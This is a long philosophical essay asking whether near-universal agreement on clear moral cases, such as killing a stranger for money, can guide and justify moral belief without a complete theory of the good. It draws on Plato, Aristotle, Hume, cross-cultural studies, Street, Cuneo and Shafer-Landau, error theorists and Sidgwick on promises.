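# Whether agreement on clear moral cases can ground morality without a complete theory of the good

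## What agreement on clear cases is supposed to do

Nearly everyone thinks it is wrong to kill an innocent person for money, but no theory of what is good or right has won nearly as much agreement. Moral philosophers have long asked whether, without an agreed theory, people can act on their agreement about such cases, and whether that agreement justifies their moral beliefs. These questions are at least as old as Plato, who wrote dialogues in Athens in the fourth century BC in which his teacher Socrates questions people about the virtues.

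### The labourer in the ditch

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, translated by Harold North Fowler (1914), Euthyphro, who thinks himself an expert on religion, is prosecuting his own father for murder. A hired workman on the family's land at Naxos got drunk, lost his temper with one of the house slaves and killed him. The father tied the workman up, threw him into a ditch and sent a messenger to Athens to ask a religious adviser what to do. He then ignored the workman, who died of hunger, cold and his bonds before the messenger returned. Euthyphro's relatives are angry with him for prosecuting. They say that his father killed nobody, that even if he did, the dead man was himself a murderer, and that it is unholy for a son to prosecute his father. Euthyphro answers that it matters only whether the killer was justified, not whose father he is.

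Euthyphro is sure that all the gods agree that whoever kills wrongfully must be punished. Socrates grants this but shows that it settles little. Defendants in court argue that they did no wrong, not that wrongdoers should go free. People dispute "who is a wrongdoer, and what he did, and when". Euthyphro's father could accept the general rule too, and the family would still disagree about whether he wrongfully killed the man he left in the ditch.

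Earlier in the conversation, Socrates compares quarrels about right and wrong with easier ones. Two people who disagree about which of two numbers is greater can do the arithmetic, and if they disagree about size or weight, they can measure or use scales. When they disagree about right and wrong, they have no such method, and they become enemies. Socrates wants Euthyphro to supply one. Euthyphro first says that holiness is what he is doing now, prosecuting a wrongdoer. Socrates objects that he did not ask for one or two of the many holy acts. He asked for the single feature that makes all of them holy, so that he can use it as a model to check any act, whoever does it. This demand for a theory, which even good examples cannot satisfy, appears near the beginning of written moral philosophy.

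### Whether one must define before one can know

In 1966 the British philosopher P. T. Geach accused Plato's Socrates of a fallacy at this point. David Wolfsdorf, in *The Socratic Fallacy and the Epistemological Priority of Definitional Knowledge*, sets out the two assumptions that Geach found in the dialogue:

- To know that you are applying a term correctly, you must be able to give a general criterion for applying it.
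- It is no use trying to reach the meaning of a term by giving examples of the things it applies to.

An inquirer is stuck if he cannot trust his examples until he has a definition and cannot use examples to find one. Geach thought it plainly mistaken to demand a criterion before trusting examples. "We know heaps of things without being able to define the terms", he wrote, and he thought a set of examples sometimes explains a term better than a formal definition does. In his view, if two people broadly agree about which acts are unjust, they can look for a criterion that fits those acts, and if they agree on a criterion, they can test acts against it. If they agree on neither, they do not know whether they mean the same thing by the word, and they will learn from the discussion only by accident.

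Several scholars, including Gregory Vlastos, have tried to clear Socrates of the charge. On their reading, he thought a definition was necessary only for controversial cases, such as the father's, and allowed that people can know the ordinary ones without it. This is close to the position examined here, so Wolfsdorf's reasons for rejecting it as an account of Plato matter. In the dialogues, ordinary cases are open to challenge too. Most Greeks would have counted harming an enemy as a standard instance of justice, but in the *Republic* Socrates argues that it is never just to harm anyone. In the *Hippias Major*, he had been praising some parts of speeches and criticising others when a questioner asked how he could know what is beautiful if he could not say what beauty is. Wolfsdorf concludes that everyone in Plato's early dialogues has strong convictions about instances, but few if any have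 knowledge. There is some contrary evidence, since scholars have collected thirty-two passages in which Socrates seems to claim some ethical knowledge for himself. Wolfsdorf accepts five of them as genuine, none from the dialogues that search for definitions.

A different defence accepts that Plato put the definition first but denies that this was a fallacy. William Prior (1998), in *Plato and the "Socratic Fallacy"*, argues that Plato meant something stricter by knowledge than Geach did. Knowledge in Plato's sense, *episteme*, requires an explanation. Someone who knows that an act is just can say why it is, which requires an account of justice. Everyday claims need explaining too, but the explanation is easy. A person who knows that it is raining can point to the window, whereas courage and piety cannot be observed in that way. Prior adds that examples are still useful. An inquirer can start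 from cases he is fairly confident about, even though he does not know that any of them is genuine, work out a criterion, and then use it to check those cases, some of which he may reject.

If Prior is right, Plato and Geach contradict each other less than it seems. Plato denies that people without a theory understand why their verdicts are correct, but he accepts that they have confident beliefs, many of them perhaps true. A confident true belief is enough to stop a man from leaving a prisoner to die in a ditch, though it doesn't give him an answer for a neighbour who disagrees.

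### Aristotle's two answers

Aristotle doubted that ethics could have the standard Socrates wanted. In Book 1 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he concedes that just actions vary so much, and opinions about them differ so much, that they seem to exist only by convention. Good things are unreliable too, since some people have been ruined by their wealth and others by their courage. But he thinks an educated person looks for only as much precision as the subject allows. It would be as foolish to demand strict proofs from an orator as to accept merely plausible arguments from a mathematician. In ethics, he says, we must be content with the truth "roughly and in outline", and with conclusions that hold for the most part. He adds that the purpose of the inquiry is action, not knowledge.

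Aristotle thought that a good upbringing takes people only so far and that they need systematic reflection to go further, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Ethics* explains. But he rejected Plato's idea that nobody can be completely virtuous without first studying mathematics, the sciences and philosophy to understand what goodness is.

Aristotle's other answer concerns where to begin. In Book 7, on weakness of will, he proposes to set out how things appear, work through the difficulties, and so prove all the reputable opinions on the matter true, or failing that, most of them and the most authoritative. Reputable opinions (*endoxa*) are those that everyone accepts, or most people, or the wise. Many modern introductions present this as his method for ethics in general. Gregory Salmieri, in *Aristotle's Non-'Dialectical' Methodology in the Nicomachean Ethics*, quotes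 a standard statement of that view in order to dispute it, and Dorothea Frede (2012), in *The Endoxon Mystique*, argues that the passage describes an exception in Aristotle's practice. Even there, by Frede's count, only two of the seven opinions he lists survive intact. A reputable opinion is plausible and worth testing, but it need not be true. Something obvious to everybody would not qualify, because nobody could raise a difficulty about it.

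Killing for money is therefore a poor example of a reputable opinion. It is closer to what Aristotle calls the facts, which a well-brought-up person already sees. In a passage that Frede translates, Aristotle says that if these are plain enough to a student, "he will not need the reason why as well". This is an unusually direct ancient statement of the idea that people can start from moral truths before they have a theory of them. But Aristotle is addressing people with good habits, and somebody has to judge which habits are good. The workman in the ditch had killed a slave, and nobody in the *Euthyphro*, including Socrates, questions the family's owning one.

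### Clear cases, hard cases and complete theories

A *clear case*, which philosophers also call a paradigm case, is an act or practice on which nearly everyone gives the same moral verdict once they understand a neutral description of it. "He killed a sleeping stranger to get the money in his coat" is neutral in this sense, but "he killed a man wrongfully" is not, because "wrongfully" already states the verdict. A *hard case* is one on which informed and careful people give different verdicts, or on which a single person cannot decide. The father's treatment of the workman is a fair example, at least as the family saw it.

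A *complete theory of the good* is a set of principles that would rank the options in every possible case. Socrates wanted a test only for holiness, but one that would work on any act. Utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total well-being, aims to be a complete theory.

Specialists are nowhere near agreeing on a complete theory of the good. *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, by David Bourget and David Chalmers, reports the answers of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers to a hundred questions. On the main families of moral theory, 32 per cent accepted or leaned towards deontology, which starts from duties, 31 per cent consequentialism, which judges acts by their outcomes, and 37 per cent virtue ethics, which starts from good character; 34 per cent gave some other answer. Respondents could pick more than one, and according to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*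 no family had more than about 25 per cent who chose it alone. People within each family also disagree about the details. On a separate question, about a third of those who answered leaned towards particularism, which holds roughly that sound moral judgement does not depend on general principles at all, and so that there is no complete theory to find.

### Three things "ground" can mean

The claim that agreement grounds morality may mean that agreement guides people's actions, justifies their moral beliefs, or makes moral claims true.

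The ditch case shows that agreement can serve one of these purposes without serving the others. Suppose the Athenians had all agreed that whoever ties up a prisoner must feed him and keep him warm until the authorities decide his fate. The father would have known what to do that night without waiting for the adviser, and his neighbours could have held him to it. But their agreement would hardly be what made it wrong to let the man starve. If they all changed their minds a year later, the next prisoner would suffer just as much, and most people would say that the Athenians had become worse, not that letting prisoners starve had become acceptable. A relativist, who thinks that a society's own code is the only standard, would disagree. Whether the agreement justified anyone's belief would depend on how the Athenians reached it. If many of them had thought the matter through separately, their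 agreement would be evidence, as the agreement of independent witnesses is, but if they were all repeating one priest, it would be about as strong as evidence from the priest alone.

Plato's *Euthyphro* contains an argument about the sense of "ground" that concerns truth. Socrates suggests an improved definition that the holy is what all the gods love, the unholy is what they all hate, and whatever they disagree about is neither or both. This theory treats morality as agreement and gives hard cases a separate category. Socrates then asks whether the gods love the holy because it is holy, or whether it is holy because they love it. Euthyphro says they love it because it is holy, and the definition fails because the gods must then be responding to something that was there before they agreed. S. Marc Cohen stresses in *Socrates on the Definition of Piety* that Socrates wants the characteristic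 that makes acts pious, not just a formula that picks out all and only the pious ones. The gods' agreement could be a perfect guide to holiness, and excellent evidence of it if they were wise, without explaining what makes anything holy.

### What people agree about

People can agree on a verdict about a particular act, on a general rule, or on the reasons behind either. In the *Euthyphro*, the disputants agree on the rule that wrongdoers must be punished but disagree about the verdict on a particular act. People who agree that killing for money is wrong may still disagree about why. A Christian may say that life belongs to God, while a utilitarian will point to the happiness lost.

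Agreement on moral rules is the easiest kind to reach and the easiest to overrate. In *It's all too subjective*, Raanan Gillon (1985), a doctor writing for other doctors, suggests that nearly everyone accepts that it is wrong to kill people, hurt them, coerce them or deprive them of their liberty "without good reason". He admits that without those last words the rules would come nowhere near universal acceptance. He even counts Hitler among those who accept them. Hitler claimed that the people he set out to exterminate were subhuman and that the world would be better off without them, and so, Gillon argues, he conceded that killing them needed a reason. But if the Nazis could accept the rule, accepting it did not restrain them, so the example weakens the argument at least as much as it supports it. The agreement still implies that anyone who kills owes other people a justification, which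 is worth having but is much less than agreement that a particular killing was wrong.

### The thesis and four objections

Gillon has a better argument, taken from the philosopher Renford Bambrough, that difficult moral questions should be compared with difficult scientific ones. People who infer from moral disagreement that ethics is mere opinion usually compare a difficult moral question, such as how to treat severely handicapped newborns, with an easy scientific one, such as the number of chromosomes in a human cell. Scientists also disagree about difficult questions, such as the causes of cancer or the origin of the universe, but nobody doubts the number of chromosomes because of it.

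In its strongest form, the thesis is that nearly everyone condemns certain acts when they are described neutrally, and still condemns them after learning the facts and thinking the matter over. People may act on these verdicts, and are justified in believing them, without a complete theory of the good. Hard cases do not remove that justification. People should also reason from the clear cases when they meet a hard one, and contradicting the clear cases counts against a theory. The thesis leaves open what makes the verdicts true.

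Relying on agreement about clear cases faces four objections. First, the agreement may be only verbal. No one denies that a wrongdoer ought to be punished, because the word "wrongdoer" already includes that judgement, and some philosophers say the same of "murder is wrong". Second, people may agree and be mistaken, as Euthyphro's household was about owning slaves. Third, the agreement may not extend to the cases where people need guidance. Euthyphro's father sent to Athens because he did not know what to do with a killer he had bound, and telling him that murderers deserve punishment would not have helped. Fourth, the agreed judgements may conflict. Euthyphro complains that his relatives honour Zeus, who chained his own father for devouring his children, yet condemn a son for taking his father to court. He thinks they cannot hold both judgements, though they are sure of each.

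## Killing and cruelty: how far people agree, and whether that is evidence

Nearly everyone agrees that murder is wrong, but "murder" means wrongful killing, so they may agree only about what the word means. Parents who follow a custom of abandoning sick newborns can sincerely say that murder is wrong, because they do not call the practice murder. The same is true of a man whose customs oblige him to kill his brother's killer.

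In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), the Scottish philosopher David Hume argued that some of the apparent agreement about morals comes from language. Writers of every age and nation praise justice, humanity and truthfulness, and people usually explain this by saying that reason works alike in everyone. Hume accepted that explanation for as much of the agreement as was real, but he pointed out that the word "virtue" already expresses praise, so nobody who speaks properly can use it to condemn. He thought the people who invented the word "charity", and used it approvingly, taught charity better than any lawgiver who wrote "be charitable" in a book. He concluded that "the merit of delivering true general precepts in ethics is indeed very small".

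Hume observed that writers can praise the same virtue but disagree about the conduct it allows. Homer and François Fénelon, a French archbishop who published a sequel to the *Odyssey* in 1699, both approved of prudence but disagreed about lying. Homer's Ulysses, his model of prudence, lies all the time, often when he has nothing to gain. Fénelon's hero, the son of Ulysses, risks his life rather than depart from the truth.

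Agreement avoids this objection only if people still agree when the case is described in neutral terms. Suppose a man killed a sleeping stranger, who had never harmed or threatened anybody, for the money in his coat. Even calling the stranger "innocent" would be risky, because the word can mean that he did not deserve to die. Or suppose a man hurts a small child badly, again and again, because he enjoys it. Anyone who speaks English can understand both descriptions and still ask whether the man did wrong, so people who answer that he did are agreeing about killing and cruelty, not just about the meanings of words. But their agreement covers fairly few killings, because the first description excludes self-defence, war, punishment, revenge and mercy, which account for most of the killings that people argue about.

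### What people in different societies condemn

How many people would condemn these two acts is a factual question that anthropologists have partly answered. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) test their theory that morality exists to solve problems of cooperation, in which everyone can do better if each person behaves in a certain way. They used game theory, the mathematics of such problems, to predict that people everywhere would regard seven kinds of behaviour as good: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly, and respecting what others already possess.

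They then searched anthropologists' accounts of 60 societies for passages in which people judged any of the seven. Of 962 such judgements, 961 were favourable. The exception came from Chuuk, a group of islands in Micronesia, where people admired open theft as a show of dominance. Most of the rules appeared in most of the societies, about equally often in every region of the world.

None of the seven rules forbids killing, however, and some can require it. Bravery often means bravery in war. Returning injuries includes revenge, and Curry and colleagues cite an earlier count in which 90 of 168 societies regarded vengeance by a victim's kin as legitimate, and 38 regarded it as a duty. In a blood feud, the avengers may kill a murderer's innocent cousin. The theory is also hard to refute. Curry and colleagues allow that people may condemn cooperation when it gets in the way of a larger cooperative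 effort, as when thieves loyally help one another rob a bank. That is sensible, but if a critic found a people who praise theft, Curry and colleagues could reply that the theft serves a larger good. Coded ethnographic records also have known faults. *Gods are watching and so what?*, a study of religious punishment in 15 cultures, lists missing data, unrepresentative samples and outdated coding schemes.

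Interviews come closer to the neutral descriptions. In *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies*, Fessler, Barrett and colleagues (2015) read seven short stories to 237 adults in their local languages. Five of the seven groups lived in small-scale societies, including the Tsimane' and Shuar of South America and the people of Yasawa, a Fijian island. The other two came from a village in western Ukraine and cities in California. The stories include a man stealing a stranger's money, a man beating his wife without provocation, and a man raping a woman he does not know, but none is about killing. Averaged over the seven stories, 95.2 per cent of participants called the act bad or extremely bad, and nobody found more than one of the acts acceptable.

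The interviewers then asked everyone to judge each act again, supposing in turn that a local authority had said it was not bad, that it had happened long ago, and that it had happened far away in another society. In all seven places, people condemned the act less if it had happened long ago or far away. In four places they also condemned it less if an authority had said it was not bad, and there was a weaker tendency in the same direction in the other three. Fessler and colleagues had expected this on evolutionary grounds. A person who condemns a neighbour may protect his own reputation and deter others from harming him, but he gains little by condemning somebody far away or long dead. The researchers measured how strongly people condemned each act, so their results do not show that anyone approved of distant rapes and thefts. The interviewers also presented the three suppositions in the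 same order every time, so repeated questioning may have had some effect on the answers.

The pattern fits a much older observation that nearly every society forbids killing within the group, and that societies differ mainly over who belongs to it. Foreigners, slaves, newborns and enemies have often had less protection or none.

People also differ over how much it matters whether the killer meant to do it. *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* describes an experiment by H. Clark Barrett and colleagues as the largest systematic cross-cultural one on this question. They gave people in ten societies, eight of them small-scale, stories about battery, theft and the poisoning of a well, and varied what the wrongdoer intended. People in every society gave intention some weight, but the amount varied greatly. In a separate experiment, McNamara and colleagues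 found that indigenous Fijians on Yasawa, who have a norm against guessing at other people's thoughts, judged accidental harms more severely than Indo-Fijians or North Americans did. The man who kills for the coat acts deliberately, so people who care mostly about intentions and people who care mostly about outcomes will both condemn him, but they will disagree about a man who kills by accident.

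Nobody has asked people in sixty societies about the case of the sleeping stranger. The existing evidence makes it likely that nearly everyone would condemn the killer if the stranger belonged to their own group, but it is less clear that they would if he belonged to an enemy group.

### Many witnesses or one

Independent agreement is much better evidence than agreement copied from a single source. Suppose ten people answer a yes-or-no question, each has a 70 per cent chance of being right, and yes and no seemed equally likely beforehand. If they worked separately and all say yes, each answer multiplies the odds on yes by 7/3, and together the ten answers raise the odds to nearly 4,800 to 1. If nine of them copied the tenth, the odds are only 7 to 3, and more people copying the same answer would not raise them.

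Shuar farmers and Ukrainian villagers did not learn their morals from the same teachers, so local upbringing is a poor explanation of why both condemn theft and rape. But they share an evolutionary history, which might explain the agreement instead. The American philosopher Sharon Street argued in 2006 that this history is a serious problem for moral realists, who hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or feels about them.

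Street argues that natural selection favoured people who cared for their children, returned favours and resented cheats, because such people left more descendants. It would have favoured them whatever the moral truth was. A realist can accept that selection had nothing to do with moral truth, but then it would be a remarkable coincidence if selection had led people to that truth. Or the realist can claim that selection favoured ancestors who were good at detecting moral truths. Street thinks this is the worse biological explanation. Parents who love their children keep them alive, and that is enough to explain why parental love spread, whether or not it is right to love one's children.

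Street rejects realism, but she writes that it seems "almost crazy" to deny that slaughtering a baby in front of its captive mother is wrong. *The moral fixed points* (Cuneo and Shafer-Landau, 2014) quotes this passage against her. Street thinks moral truths depend on people's evaluative attitudes, so the evolution of those attitudes need not lead anyone away from the truth. Joshua Greene and Peter Singer use narrower arguments of the same kind against particular intuitions.

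A shared cause does not by itself discredit a belief. Everyone can see that an oak is taller than a bush, and everyone's eyes are products of the same evolution. A thousand observers are little better evidence than one, but one is enough, because ancestors who misjudged size fared worse. A moral realist therefore does not need independent witnesses if the faculty they share is reliable. Street argues that we lack the same reason to trust our moral faculty, because ancestors with false moral beliefs would have done just as well if those beliefs made them cooperate.

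The cross-cultural evidence partly supports her. Curry and colleagues predicted their seven rules from the advantages of cooperation, without having to ask whether any of the rules was true. Fessler and colleagues also used evolutionary reasoning to predict that people would condemn distant wrongs less severely, and they were right in all seven places. Neither prediction accounts well for the conviction that torturing a foreign child is just as bad as torturing a neighbour's. Many people hold this conviction, and they probably reached it some other way, perhaps by noticing that the distance makes no difference to the child. Fewer people share it than are horrified by cruelty close to home, but it is harder to explain away as a product of evolution.

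Realists have several replies. David Enoch argues that survival is at least somewhat good, so selection pushed people roughly towards the truth by making them value what helps them survive. This argument assumes one moral belief to defend the others, but any defence of eyesight must also rely on eyesight. Thomas Nagel's reply, which Cuneo recounts in *Dissolving the Debunker’s Puzzle*, is bolder. Nagel grants that realism conflicts with what evolutionary biology, as usually understood, implies about moral judgement, and concludes that biology's account of moral judgement must be wrong. *Questioning origins* raises a smaller difficulty for debunkers: anyone who traces morality to the evolution of certain emotions has to decide which emotions are moral, and that decision already contains ethical assumptions. The objection is fair, but Street's argument could survive it, since selection would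 have helped shape the moral emotions on almost any list of them.

### Moral fixed points

The coincidence is remarkable only if a great many moral systems might have been the true one. Street holds that "as a purely conceptual matter, these independent normative truths might be anything", so nothing in the concept of badness rules out survival being bad. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau disagree, because they think the concept of wrongness has some content built into it.

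They begin with what makes a set of rules a *moral* system rather than a system of etiquette or prudence. In their view, any reasonably comprehensive and consistent moral system for beings like us, in a world like ours, must include many claims that they call moral fixed points. Examples are that it is wrong to slaughter a fellow person for recreation, to torture others just because they have inconvenienced you, or to humiliate people simply for pleasure. "Beings like us" are mortal, feel pain and have some sympathy for others. The restriction rules out strange possibilities, such as a world where people who have been killed come back to life soon after.

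All these acts are wrong *pro tanto*, which means their wrongness always counts against them but something weightier could override it. A fixed point therefore does not quite settle whether an act is wrong overall. To condemn the man who took the money from the coat, one must also judge that the money does not outweigh the stranger's life. That judgment is easy if he wanted a holiday, but harder if he needed the money for his daughter's operation.

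Cuneo and Shafer-Landau then argue that the fixed points are conceptual truths. They have no general test for one, but they look for four signs:

- If the claim is true at all, it could not have been false.
- It helps to mark the boundary of a subject, so that a person who rejects it seems to be talking about something else.
- People who understand it find its denial bewildering.
- Anyone who could know it could do so just by understanding it, without observation.

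They think the fixed points have all four, and that this is good reason, though not proof, to believe the fixed points are conceptual truths. By their definition, a claim that x is F is a conceptual truth when the essence of the concept F requires it to apply to everything that fits x. So if the essence of the concept of wrongness requires it to apply to every case of recreational slaughter, then "recreational slaughter is wrong" is true because of that concept, and no separate moral fact is needed to make it true.

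This looks like Hume's objection again, because the agreement still comes from the meaning of a moral word. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau would reply that conceptual truths need not be empty or obvious. Many philosophers took knowledge to be justified true belief until Edmund Gettier published counterexamples in 1963. His conclusion that justified true belief is not enough for knowledge is plausibly a conceptual truth, yet it was new to them. Hume complained that "be charitable" adds nothing to "charity", but "recreational slaughter is wrong" specifies which acts are wrong, even if the concept guarantees its truth.

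If Cuneo and Shafer-Landau are right, Street's coincidence disappears, because every candidate for the true morality contains the fixed points. A debunker could reply that selection may also have made these claims feel like conceptual truths. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau think this unlikely. They regard the ability to recognise conceptual truths as a by-product of general reasoning, like the ability to do set theory, and they know of no evidence that selection has distorted it. That is plausible for set theory, but one of their four signs of a conceptual truth is that people are bewildered when someone denies it, and an evolved horror of cruelty could produce that bewilderment at least as easily as insight into a concept could.

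They also claim that the fixed points "have gained near-universal endorsement across times and cultures". On their view, people who reject the fixed points have some conceptual deficiency, and their dissent is no more reason for doubt than the opinions of the millions who think the earth is less than 7,000 years old. One such deficiency is the confused belief that "wrong" does not apply to how one treats outsiders, "such as those conquered in battle". But societies differ most over whom they protect. Either a large part of humanity has misunderstood the concept of wrongness, or societies agree only on the words "fellow person" and each decides for itself who counts as one. In the second case, Hume's objection still has some force.

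### Whether error theorists misunderstand "wrong"

The philosophers who most openly reject the fixed points are error theorists. J. L. Mackie, who gave error theory its name in 1977, held that people who call an act wrong mean to state an objective fact, and that there are no such facts. Such a fact would give everyone a reason to avoid the act, whatever they wanted, and Mackie thought this too strange, or "queer", to exist. An error theorist may still hate cruelty as much as anyone and do all he can to prevent it, while denying that "cruelty is wrong" is true.

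Cuneo and Shafer-Landau must say that the error theorist is deficient in the concept of wrongness. Ingram (2015), in *The Moral Fixed Points*, thinks their theory fails because of this. Error theorists and realists like Cuneo and Shafer-Landau agree about what moral words mean but disagree about what exists, so the error theorist does not lack the concept. He has not reasoned carelessly either. He organizes his intuitions, looks for a theory that would make them true, revises it when it fails, and concludes that the intuitions are mistaken only if no revision works. Philosophers reason this way about time and free will, and nobody accuses them of failing to understand the words.

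In reply, Kyriacou (2017), in *Moral Fixed Points and Conceptual Deficiency*, distinguishes ordinary life from philosophical reflection. He argues that in ordinary life an error theorist sees that torturing children for fun is wrong as quickly as anybody else, and resists the thought only on reflection, because of his philosophical commitments. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman calls this "theory-induced blindness". Kyriacou suspects that its cause is a narrow-minded attachment to strict naturalism, the view that the natural sciences describe everything there is. He also objects that Ingram has not explained why the fixed points show the four signs of conceptual truth.

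Evers and Streumer (2016), in *Are the Moral Fixed Points Conceptual Truths?*, had already offered an explanation. They compare the fixed points with the claim that God rewards benevolence. A Christian may think that no faith without this belief is really Christianity, but the concepts in the claim cannot be enough to make it true, since it is false if God does not exist. They guarantee at most that *if* God rewards anything, he rewards benevolence. Likewise, the concept of wrongness guarantees at most that if anything is wrong, recreational slaughter is. An error theorist can accept this without misunderstanding the concept, because he thinks that nothing is wrong. He can also agree that people find his view bewildering, and explain that they do because it is emotionally hard to accept.

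Cuneo and Shafer-Landau might object that nobody needs to say "if anything is a bachelor, unmarried men are bachelors". Evers and Streumer answer that "bachelor" and "unmarried man" are the same concept, so any unmarried man is a bachelor, whereas an act can be recreational slaughter without being wrong if nothing is wrong. Ingram (2018), in *Are Moral Error Theorists Intellectually Vicious?*, uses Evers and Streumer's explanation against Kyriacou. He argues that error theorists are blind to the fixed points only if the fixed points are conceptual truths, which is the matter in dispute. Narrow-minded naturalism would not explain every case of blindness either, since someone could find moral facts too strange to believe in and still think that consciousness lies beyond natural science.

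Evers and Streumer seem to have the stronger argument in this exchange, but their concession is valuable. If killing a stranger for money is wrong so long as anything is, then a moral theory that permits it while condemning other things is mistaken, whether or not moral facts exist. People who cannot agree about what makes moral claims true can therefore still use the clear case to test theories. Richard Swinburne (2024), in *How to Define ‘Moral Realism’*, uses the fixed points in a similar way. By his definition, a moral system must include almost all of certain fixed points, and he leaves the rest to further reflection.

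A worse problem for Cuneo and Shafer-Landau is that somebody could have a different concept. Evers and Streumer imagine an "anti-moralist" who uses a word much as others use "wrong", avoiding acts he applies it to and blaming people who commit them. But he thinks it is a conceptual truth that the word applies to stopping a recreational slaughter. If having a concept is enough to make such claims true, his are as true as anyone's. If it is not enough, and the world must also contain real wrongness, the realist must again defend moral facts over and above the natural ones, which the appeal to concepts was supposed to make unnecessary.

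Street also uses imaginary communities of this kind, and asks what could decide whose sense of "good" is the right one. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) endorses Timothy Williamson's reply that the two communities may simply be talking about different things, in which case both may be stating truths that do not depend on anybody's attitudes. But this reply does not tell anyone which community's sense of "good" to live by. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau themselves ask why anyone should follow morality rather than "schmorality", a system without the fixed points, but they decline to answer, saying that every realist faces the same difficulty. David Killoren has since argued against them that the fixed points give people no reason to care about morality. Kyriacou answers that the fixed points necessarily matter to a rational agent, and that an agent to whom they seem not to matter has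 failed to be fully rational. An anti-moralist with his own idea of rationality could make the same argument in return.

### Being surer of the verdict than of the argument

Cuneo and Shafer-Landau also have an objection to error theory that does not depend on concepts. They object that error theorists reject "recreational slaughter is wrong", which hardly anyone doubts, on the basis of premises that philosophers continue to dispute, such as that no reason applies to people regardless of what they want. The philosopher G. E. Moore argued similarly against scepticism about the external world when he held up his hands and said he was more certain that they existed than of any premise in the sceptic's argument.

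A person who is 99 per cent sure that it was wrong to kill the man for his coat cannot consistently be more than 1 per cent sure that no moral claim is true. If an argument for error theory has three independent premises and he is 80 per cent sure of each, he is about 51 per cent sure of all three together. If the premises entail error theory, some of these figures must change, and most people will feel that he should lower his confidence in the premises rather than in the wrongness of the killing. But consistency alone does not determine which figures to change. Ingram can point out that philosophers often revise what seemed obvious, and Street can add that natural selection would have produced just such strong confidence in certain moral judgements. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau use this comparison of confidence as a reason not to be shaken by error theory, not as a proof of realism.

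The appeal to clear cases is quite strong as a defence against error theory. Streumer argues for an error theory about all normative judgements, but he also argues that nobody, including himself, can believe it. The theory could still be true, but an argument that cannot convince even Streumer gives other people little reason to stop condemning murderers.

In papers published since 2008, the British philosopher Nigel Pleasants argues that the wrongness of killing an innocent person is a basic certainty rather than a belief held to some degree. He draws on *On Certainty*, the notes in which Ludwig Wittgenstein discussed Moore's hands. Wittgenstein thought it odd for Moore to say that he *knew* he had hands, since in ordinary circumstances nobody seriously doubts that they have hands or has evidence for it that is more certain than the fact itself. People show this certainty when they reach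 for a cup without checking that they have hands. Similarly, most people who want a neighbour's car never think of killing him for it, so they don't have to decide against it on moral grounds. Any reason a philosopher gives for thinking such a killing wrong will be less certain than its wrongness.

Pleasants's account describes well how most people live with the prohibition on killing, and it explains why they can act on it without a theory. It does less to justify the prohibition. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau claim that people know the fixed points by understanding them, but for Pleasants the wrongness of killing is not something people know, so their agreement can hardly be evidence for it. People can also be certain in this way of things that are false, as Euthyphro's household was certain that owning slaves was acceptable.

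## Keeping promises: Sidgwick's test of common sense and Ross's answer

Almost everyone agrees that people should keep their promises. Unlike the agreement about killing for money, this agreement covers a general rule that people use most days. In *Methods of Ethics* (1874), Henry Sidgwick asked whether agreement on such rules survives an attempt to state them exactly. Sidgwick was a Cambridge philosopher and a utilitarian, but he spent much of the book on common-sense morality, the rules and verdicts that most people in a society accept without a theory. He wanted to know whether any of these rules could support intuitionism, the view that people can know some moral claims without deriving them from anything else. An intuition here is a moral judgement that seems true on reflection and is not inferred from other beliefs. Sidgwick thought promise-keeping was simpler and more definite than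 the other common rules, and so the most likely to be an axiom.

### Where agreement about promises stops

A man who merely announces that he will drink no alcohol for a year, and drinks some after a week, is at worst inconsistent. If he had pledged to abstain, people would call him untrustworthy. Sidgwick inferred that the duty comes from the expectations a person deliberately raises in somebody else, and that a promise binds fully when both sides understood it in the same way. He believed thoughtful people also accept that the person who received a promise may cancel it, and that a promise cannot remove an earlier duty, since otherwise anyone could escape a duty by promising not to perform it. Sidgwick did not mind that few people could list these conditions unprompted, because most people cannot define a circle either, yet they accept the definition once somebody explains it.

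People disagree about other conditions. Most think a man need not keep a promise he would never have made without being lied to. But Sidgwick found no settled opinion on cases where the lie was only one reason for the promise, or where the other party hinted at something false or kept quiet, as the law often allowed, about a defect in what he was selling. He also found none on promises made partly because of intimidation.

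People ordinarily think they should keep promises to the dead, who can no longer suffer from a breach but also cannot release anyone. Suppose a woman promised her dying father to keep his shop open, and a new road then took away all its customers. Some people would hold her to her words, and some would say the duty has lapsed. Sidgwick thought most would tell her to do what her father would have wanted, but she would have to guess his wishes about a situation he never imagined. When circumstances change greatly after a promise to a living person, everyone agrees that he ought to release the promiser, but people disagree about whether the promise still binds if he refuses. If we settle this by saying that every promise tacitly assumes things will stay much the same, we can no longer say exactly what anyone has promised.

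Finally, keeping a promise may harm the person to whom it was made. It would be a crime to give a man what one knows to be poison, even if he stubbornly believes it is wholesome food and demands it as promised. In milder cases, where the promiser has only come to think that the thing will do more harm than good, one of them must defer to the other's judgement, and Sidgwick could find no agreed point at which the promiser should be the one to defer.

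### Four conditions for a self-evident principle

Sidgwick set four conditions for treating an apparently self-evident principle as certain. Its terms must be clear and precise, and it must still seem self-evident after careful reflection. It must also be consistent with the other principles accepted as self-evident, and other competent judges must not reject it.

"Keep your promises" fails the first condition because its boundaries are unclear, as the shop and the poison show. The second condition excludes habits and strong feelings that people mistake for insight. For instance, people can tell at once what is polite, though only custom makes it so. Sidgwick thought people were confident of the unqualified rule about promises only because they had overlooked the exceptions, and would begin to hesitate if they considered them fairly. The rule has trouble meeting the third condition when duties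 conflict. A man who has promised all his spare money to an undeserving friend should not give it to a deserving hospital instead, but it is less clear that he should keep the promise if doing so would deprive his children of a good education.

The fourth condition rests on an argument about disagreement. If two people contradict each other, at least one is wrong. If neither has more reason to think the other mistaken than himself, neither can be certain. Sidgwick thought most people might favour some of the qualifications and oppose others, but he saw no consensus on any of them.

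Rewording the rule might satisfy some of these conditions, but the rule would then fail others. Nearly everyone accepts the short version, but it is too vague to settle the hard cases. A version with a clause for every kind of fraud, injury and change of circumstances would settle them, but it would no longer seem self-evident, and many people would reject parts of it.

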